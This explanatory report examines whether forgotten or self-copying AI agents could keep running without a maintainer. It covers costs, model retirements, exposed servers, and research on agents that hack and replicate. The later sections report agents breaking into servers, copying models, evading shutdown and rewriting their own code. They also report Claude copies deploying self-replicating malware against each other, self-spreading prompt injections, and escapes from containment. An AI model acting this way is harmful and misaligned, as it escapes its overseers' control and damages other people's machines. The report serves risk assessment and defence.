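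None of these scans reach inside private networks. A company with no vulnerable machines on the open internet may still have hundreds behind its firewall, as TSMC did when new equipment brought WannaCry into its factories.

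## What an abandoned AI agent needs to keep running

Conficker survives in factories partly because the owners need the infected computers anyway and the worm costs them almost nothing. A forgotten AI agent benefits from the same neglect, but it needs more than a worm does: a computer, a model, working keys and passwords, and usually someone to pay the bills. Many will therefore stop within a year or two without anyone deciding to stop them. The ones most likely to last run a model on a computer somebody already owns or add a small charge to a large bill.

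The simplest case is an agent that does not copy itself and whose owner has forgotten about it. OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026, is the best-known program that could end up this way. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes it as an open-source assistant that people run themselves and contact through apps such as WhatsApp. Its "heartbeat" starts actions when certain conditions arise, without waiting for a message. If an owner set it up to sort incoming email and then lost interest, it could keep doing so for months.

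### Who can stop it

| What the agent needs | Who can take it away | Does it end if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|
| A computer the owner already has | The owner | Not until the computer breaks or someone switches it off |
| A rented server | The owner or the hosting company | Usually, once payments stop |
| A hosted model | The provider | Usually, when the provider retires the model |
| A model stored on the computer | Whoever controls the computer | No |
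| Keys and passwords | The owner, an administrator or the service | Only if they have an expiry date |
| Money | The cardholder, the bank or the provider | Prepaid credit runs out and cards expire |

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), an OpenClaw agent typically needs keys for the model and logins for whatever accounts it uses on its owner's behalf. A model key is a code that identifies which customer the provider should charge. Since 10 September 2026, OpenAI customers have been able to give a new project key an expiry date, and administrators have been able to require one, according to *Laidiena piezīmes*, the Latvian edition of OpenAI's release notes. A key without an expiry date presumably works until someone revokes it.

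Losing one credential may not stop the agent. If the owner changes their email password, the agent can no longer read the email, but it may keep calling the model to work out what went wrong, leaving the owner to pay for calls that accomplish nothing.

How long a forgotten agent keeps running also depends on how its owner pays. Google introduced prepaid and postpaid plans for its Gemini models in March 2026, along with spending caps. An agent on a prepaid plan stops when the credit runs out, while one on a postpaid plan can continue until the card expires or the charges reach a cap. Some agents may have no model bill. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen with a free tier in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

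### When the provider retires the model

The main providers retire models often. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the equivalent page from OpenAI, and Google's announcements.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 2 months |
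| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-4o (older version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026, then rerouted | 1 month |

These models last between 14 and 29 months from their version dates, and an agent set up later has less time before its model is retired. Requests to a retired Claude model return an error. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, from the automation service Make, warned customers that any automation still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. For an agent tied to one model, retirement works much like the shutdown date built into the CodeRedII worm, except that the provider sets the date and a wrong clock on the agent's computer makes no difference.

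Anthropic and OpenAI email customers who are still using a model before they retire it. If an owner has forgotten an agent, that email may be their first reminder in months that it exists. The owner might then switch the agent off, or move it to a newer model and forget it again.

Google often redirects requests to another model instead of refusing them. Since 1 December 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the newer model's rates. Some old agents will still fail, because the newer model handles tools differently and no longer accepts some settings. The next change should cause fewer failures. On 15 December, Google will start sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which accepts them in the same format. Unlike an orphaned worm, a forgotten agent could therefore become more capable without anyone updating it.

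Redirection does not guarantee that an agent will keep working. Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026. In September it said it would keep serving the 2.5 models to existing users "until further notice", but six weeks later it announced that it was retiring two of them. Google says that requests to retired models on its separate cloud platform typically return an error.

Retiring a model does not remove the agent's program from the computer. The program may still start on schedule, receive an error and try again. The owner's passwords are also still stored there. If someone changed the model name in the settings to that of an available model, the agent could resume where it left off.

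### How large a model of its own would be

An agent can avoid retirement dates and model keys by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, but it then needs far more storage and computing power than a worm.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of internet-facing servers that run Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. The most common model on those servers, smollm2:135m, takes up 271 megabytes, about 720,000 times the size of the 376-byte Slammer worm. It is still very small for a language model and probably not much use as an agent.

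Qwen3.6-27B, a more capable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs on a single high-end GPU (the type of chip that most AI models run on), according to The Slop News. The model consists of about 27 billion numbers (the "27B" in its name). At the usual two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, about 144 million times the size of Slammer. Storing each number in half a byte reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, but makes the model somewhat worse. The strongest open-weight models are much larger and need several GPUs.

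A forgotten agent's size matters less than a worm's, because the owner has already installed the model and it doesn't have to be sent anywhere. But the agent still needs hardware that can run the model, which limits where it can last. Conficker can survive on a control computer from 2003, but Qwen3.6-27B could not run there at any useful speed. A machine that can run the model is expensive enough that its owner will probably want to use or sell it.

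### What it costs to forget an agent

Suppose an agent runs every half hour, each time reading 20,000 tokens of email and instructions and writing 500. (A token is a short word or part of a longer one.) It would read 960,000 tokens and write 24,000 each day. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-5, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the agent would cost about $2.16 a day, or $65 a month.

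Real agents can cost more. In *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS*, a blog post written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, klaud-0x puts the agent's subscription at $110 a month.

Renting a GPU to run a local model could cost much more than calling a hosted one. At an assumed $1 an hour, the GPU would cost $720 a month, even if the agent did nothing. But if the owner already had the GPU and it drew 300 watts around the clock, the electricity would cost about $1 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The GPU would draw much less while the agent was idle, and the cost would be hard to pick out on a household bill.

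The comparison with forgotten PCs therefore holds for only some agents. An agent on a rented GPU resembles the copies of WannaCry that encrypted their hosts' files, because both give the owner a strong reason to act. An agent that uses a small model on an office computer is much closer to Conficker, because the computer has other uses and nobody receives a separate bill for the agent.

Hosted agents fall in between, and how long they last probably depends on whose account they use. A hobbyist is likely to notice $65 a month on a card statement. For a company that spends $50,000 a month on AI models, the same agent is 0.13% of the bill, and the person who set it up may have left. The company will also keep its payment card up to date for other reasons, so the agent will most likely run until the provider retires its model.

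People may also notice what an agent does. If it sends colleagues a wrong report every Monday, one of them will eventually complain. An agent that files the same report in a folder nobody opens could keep running for as long as its model remains available.

### Servers that nobody updates

The best evidence on AI software that people leave running comes from Xu and colleagues, who scanned the internet for Ollama servers on 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses, with about 13,000 on an average day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and only 4.4% on 180 days or more.

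The 6,619 long-lived addresses were only 4.4% of the total, but they accounted for at least 1.19 million of the 4.8 million daily sightings. On an average day, they therefore made up at least about a quarter of the servers online. Some of the short-lived addresses may also belong to long-lived servers whose addresses changed, as happened with machines infected with Torpig.

Few of the servers received updates. Xu and colleagues picked five security flaws in Ollama and tracked the addresses running versions without the fix. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw. The rest had disappeared or were still running an old version. They call this a "deploy-and-leave pattern".

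The owners of servers running old versions may still have been using them, since people often use software every day without updating it. Some of the servers may also have been decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024, the last release before the fix for a well-known flaw, which makes it an obvious choice for a decoy. Decoys would also help explain why servers with versions that old became slightly more common during the year.

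An Ollama server provides a model to any program that sends it a request, but it is not itself an agent. Ollama has no built-in password check, so a stranger who finds an exposed server can use its model for free. A forgotten server could therefore keep someone else's agent running. The stranger could also delete the model.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found a similar mix of short-lived and persistent servers among those that give agents access to tools. Of the 464 it confirmed on 21 July, 193 were unreachable three days later, but only 9 of the 41 with the most serious security problems had gone. One plausible reason is that an owner who has stopped paying attention neither fixes the server nor switches it off.

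### Conflicting counts of OpenClaw

Most counts of OpenClaw come from companies that sell security products or data, and they differ widely.

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 copies exposed to the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys sells internet scanning data.
- Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, passed on a February count by SecurityScorecard, another security company.
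- An executive at Cato Networks, which sells network security, looked up the number during an interview in late March and found nearly 500,000, according to Claw Times. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats this figure.
- CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March and says the number had fallen sharply since February.

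The last two figures both come from Censys data and are only days apart, yet one is about eight times the other. The lower figure, 63,070, counts copies that responded to a probe that day. It is the safer one to use, because the higher figure may include old records or several records for the same machine.

These counts don't measure how many agents their owners had abandoned. OpenClaw was only a few months old, and many of the copies were probably in daily use. The later fall is just as hard to interpret, because an owner can hide an agent from the internet without stopping it. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own computer, so a scan would miss a forgotten copy on an ordinary home PC.

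Model providers could measure abandonment much better, because they can see which API keys make regular, automatic requests even though the customer has not logged in for months. OpenClaw has no central kill switch, as Claw Times points out, so revoking these keys may also be the only practical way to stop many forgotten copies at once. This would not affect copies that use local models.

Even a daily count of agents can change sharply overnight. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) covers 15 tools that use AI agents to break into computers, some of them built for legitimate security testing. The number of copies exposed to the internet rose from just under 3,700 to about 4,200 between 22 and 23 November, mainly because the count for one tool tripled. The increase suggests that people were starting new copies or that the scan had become better at finding them,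 but it is little help in estimating how many old copies nobody was using.

### Agents that pay their own way

An agent that earned enough to cover its costs would not need its owner's card. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the necessary parts already exist. An agent would struggle to open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it can hold cryptocurrency, which some model services and cloud hosts accept. klaud-0x describes how the agent could not sign up for the payment service Stripe, which requires a real face. It could accept cryptocurrency but had not earned anything, so its owner was still paying.

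How long an abandoned agent lasts depends on the gap between its costs and its income. If it starts with a balance B, spends c a day and earns r a day, the money lasts B/(c − r) days. With $600 and costs of $4 a day, an agent that earns nothing lasts 150 days. If it earns $3 a day, it lasts 600 days, and if it earns $4 or more, its money can last indefinitely.

A Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, according to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*. Five ran out of money. The sixth, nicknamed Sami, was still running after five months and reportedly earned money much as a freelancer would. Its balance over time would be better evidence that it could support itself than its survival alone, which would not prove it, because $600 lasts five months at $4 a day.

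Other agents have done worse. Product Hunt's *build or die* describes a service that gives agents a small budget and shuts them down when it runs out. Its maker says 13 of more than 20 agents had failed, including one that spent $11 a day on a Claude model and lasted less than a week. Many of these budgets may have been too small to give agents time to find customers, so the failures are weak evidence that agents cannot support themselves.

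Money also solves only one of the agent's problems. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that whoever administers the server can shut it down, however much cryptocurrency the agent has. The provider of the agent's model can also retire it. build or die's own web page, *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, now says that the service's first season is offline. Any agent in that season that still had money would presumably have lost its computer anyway.

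## Whether self-copying AI agents could survive without a maintainer

A forgotten agent that runs on one computer lasts no longer than that computer, but one that copied itself to other machines could outlive them all if, as with a worm, its reproduction number (the average number of new copies each copy makes) stayed above one.

In 2024, the evaluation group METR described a "rogue replication threat model", which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a distinct class of threat in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, believes that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

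Two critics responded to Palisade's experiments rather than to METR. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told *The Guardian* that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that even moderate monitoring could make the results look much less alarming. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

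AI companies have also given the risk less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### From separate skills to chains of copies

RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, measured four skills in earlier models: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's files, setting the model up on a computer, and keeping it there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries would meet it. RepliBench also tested the skills separately, so it could not show whether an agent could combine them.

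Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in 2026. The agent had to break into a prepared server, copy an AI model and its supporting software there, and get the new copy to answer requests. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own files, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

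These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. A population's survival depends on the rate with refusals included, since a copy that refuses makes no further copies. Including refusals lowers Qwen3.6-27B's rate to 27% and a larger Qwen model's rate from 19% to 7%. But the refusals were inconsistent, and further training can remove them from an open-weight model.

Copies could also make copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each step used a different target, so the decline does not show that later copies were worse. At the third step, 96% of the agents that accepted the task took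 full control of the target, compared with 64% at the first. Most failures came afterwards, during copying.

Each target had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

### An AI worm on a simulated company network

In a harder test, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and small devices. They did not tell the worm what vulnerabilities the machines had. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on one GPU. In 15 runs of one week each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations.

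Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Most of the failures were due to mistakes in the code the model wrote. But the worm's many copies retried machines that others had failed to enter. Once a copy controlled a machine, it installed a new copy there 88% of the time, using tools the researchers had written for that purpose.

The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or other active defences. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs that the worm did not have to take over, so these runs did not show that it could run entirely on its victims' computers. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

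Nobody cleaned any machines during the runs either, so the experiment measured how fast the worm spread, but not whether it could copy itself faster than owners removed the copies.

### What a reproduction number above one requires

An agent's reproduction number, R, can be written as

R = a × v × p × L

Here a is the number of machines a copy tries to take over each day, v is the share of those machines that are suitable, p is the chance of success on a suitable machine, and L is the average number of days a copy lasts.

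Palisade's tests give rough values for a and p. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so suppose a copy makes 24 attempts a day. Suppose also that 33% of attempts on suitable machines succeed and that copies last ten days. R is then 24 × v × 0.33 × 10, or about 79v, which is above one if more than 1.3% of the machines are suitable. The table also shows the share needed if copies last only a day, or if only 6% of attempts succeed, as at the third step of Palisade's chain.

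| Average life of a copy | Share needed if 33% of attempts succeed | Share needed if 6% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| 1 day | 13% | 69% |

An agent that could reject unsuitable machines in less than an hour would need a smaller share of machines to be vulnerable. But the worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread much more slowly than assumed here. If the number of copies rose steadily from 1 to about 21 over the week, there were 11 on average, and each made a new copy about every four days. If defenders had removed copies after three days on average, R would have been below one even on a network where every machine was vulnerable. The worm probably spread faster at first, before it ran out of easy targets.

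### Finding new ways in

The strongest argument that AI agents could outlast ordinary worms is that they do not depend on a fixed set of flaws. Conficker has fewer machines to infect as owners patch or replace old ones, but an agent could exploit flaws disclosed after its release. Guan and colleagues tested this on three machines with flaws disclosed in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. However, the researchers had given it published information about the flaws, and abandoned agents would have to find that information themselves.

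Finding an unpublished flaw is harder. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, argue that the main bottleneck for highly damaging worms is "elite exploits", attacks that work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and need no action by the user. WannaCry used one that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an attack within three months. The median expert said 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 people. The survey took place before the rapid progress of 2026, so Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

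However, an AI population might survive without elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that could cause billions of dollars of damage, whereas a residual population needs only a steady supply of neglected machines.

Newer models are already finding previously unknown flaws in real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, though the model solved none at the top level.

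Models have also become much better at breaking into whole networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

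AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that AI can find ways into a network, but it does not show that an AI population could survive. The test covered breaking in, not self-copying, and OpenAI can cut off access to both models. An open-weight model with the same skill would be more worrying because its developer could not cut off access to copies already downloaded. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and later found smaller gaps. It cautioned that these findings do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

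### How many machines could run a copy

The shortage of suitable computers is probably the strongest reason to doubt that abandoned agents would persist. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few internet-facing servers have GPUs large enough for the models they tested. For a rough sense of scale, roughly 13,000 exposed Ollama servers are online on an average day, whereas Conficker had millions of machines to infect. Many of the Ollama servers run only very small models, and an agent could not necessarily take them over.

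The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly avoids this limit. Its copies on weaker machines query a model on a GPU machine that the worm has already captured. This lets the worm infect many more devices, but the copies on weaker machines depend on the GPU machines. For the worm to last, each captured GPU machine must lead to the capture of more than one other.

Suppose each GPU machine, together with the weaker machines it supports, leads to 20 new infections before its owner cleans it. If one in 50 of those infections is on a suitable GPU machine, each GPU machine produces an average of only 0.4 replacements. The worm would die out, even though it would look very successful to anyone counting all its infections.

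Smaller models could run on many more devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In the report's tests, a model with about nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

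Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

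Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. If it doubled every five days when nobody removed any copies, each copy would make a new one about every seven days, so copies would have to last longer than that on average for the population to sustain itself. Infections by the Mozi botnet, which targets similar devices, appeared to last only about two days on average. At that lifespan, each AI copy would make about 0.3 new copies on average, and the population would shrink. It would do better on devices that people rarely restart or clean.

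Spreading one model over several devices would create another weakness. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, reports that Anthropic ran a small model across 15 TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. The test did not cover self-copying. If each box had a 1% chance of dropping out on any day, a single box would last 100 days on average, but a group of 15 would lose its first box after about seven. The group would stop working unless it could replace the missing box or manage without it.

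An agent with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them, but apart from the case of Sami, there is little evidence that agents can earn enough to do so.

### Noticing and removing the copies

Running a capable model is much harder to hide than running Conficker. Air and colleagues list unusual GPU use, network scanning and large file transfers among the signs of a self-copying agent. Their larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. However, a copy could be less conspicuous at an AI company, where large transfers and busy GPUs are routine.

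Air and colleagues point out that a new copy takes under an hour to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. This comparison may be too favourable to the agent, because the ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, many of which use little computing power, and a company that pays for expensive GPUs has a reason to check what they are doing. On a neglected machine, however, a copy could last far longer than ten days. No one has measured how long an AI copy would last in either setting, although its lifespan matters as much to the reproduction number as the agent's skill.

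Guan and colleagues emphasise that their worm has no central point that defenders could shut down, and that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. This would make a sudden takedown difficult, but it would not stop a gradual decline. Conficker's last version could also pass files directly between machines, yet Conficker lost about 37% of its infections a year in a typical country.

Defenders could use AI to speed up removal. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet as "kinds of white blood cells". Such agents would need maintainers of their own, and they would face the legal problem that Sekoia had with PlugX, because they would be altering other people's computers.

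### Errors and drift in the copies

Computers can copy a model's files exactly, so the model need not get worse with each copy. The agent's instructions, notes and supporting code are more likely to change. The worm built by Guan and colleagues sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Such a change might repair a copy or break it, and without a maintainer, nobody would correct the harmful changes.

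Selection could do some of a maintainer's work, as it did among the altered copies of WannaCry, because broken agents would leave no copies. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce with mutations and evolve. Selection improved the models, adapted them to narrow niches, and lowered their mutation rate. Unlike any living organism, a language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, which would protect it from harmful mutations but could also end its evolution.

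An agent that drifted from its original task could last as long as any other if it kept copying itself, much as WannaCry survived after losing its ability to encrypt files. Drift would threaten the population only if it made copies stop reproducing, get noticed sooner or interfere with one another.

Copies of an agent could plausibly interfere with one another. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a shared program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Copies whose instructions had drifted apart might do something similar.

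### Malware that depends on a hosted model

Malware that relies on a hosted model to plan is much easier to stop, because the provider can revoke its keys or retire the model. Once access ends, every copy loses the ability to plan, even if the files remain on thousands of machines. Any attack written into the code itself might still work, in which case the malware would keep spreading as an ordinary worm.

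Guan and colleagues cite a real espionage campaign in which a Claude agent carried out 80–90% of the operations by itself. Anthropic can end such a campaign, once detected, by closing the accounts behind it, but no company can stop an open-weight model running on a captured machine that way.

A self-copying prompt is text that leads an AI agent to copy it into emails or files, where other agents may read it and do the same. Any agent that reads the text and can send messages could be a host, so the prompt doesn't need to bring its own model, and the host's owner already pays for the computing. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal testing system found such prompts in simulations, with no effect outside them.

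OpenAI's remedy is to train future models not to spread such prompts. For agents on hosted models, this could work like a patch that the provider installs for everyone at once. Agents that run an old open-weight model would not receive it, and old emails and files that contain the prompt could keep infecting them.

### Whether it has happened outside a laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a self-sustaining AI population outside a laboratory. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, written in October, Sourbut (2026) says that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment. His main example is an attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He describes full escape as still hypothetical. To sustain a population, agents would have to escape and also replace the copies they lost.

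The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that no such population exists. Agents that ran their own models would not need to contact a common server, so defenders would have no obvious address to sinkhole. Network telescopes might record the agents' scans, but analysts could not easily tell them apart from those of an ordinary worm. Someone who found an unfamiliar model running on their GPU machine might delete it without learning that it had come from another victim's machine.
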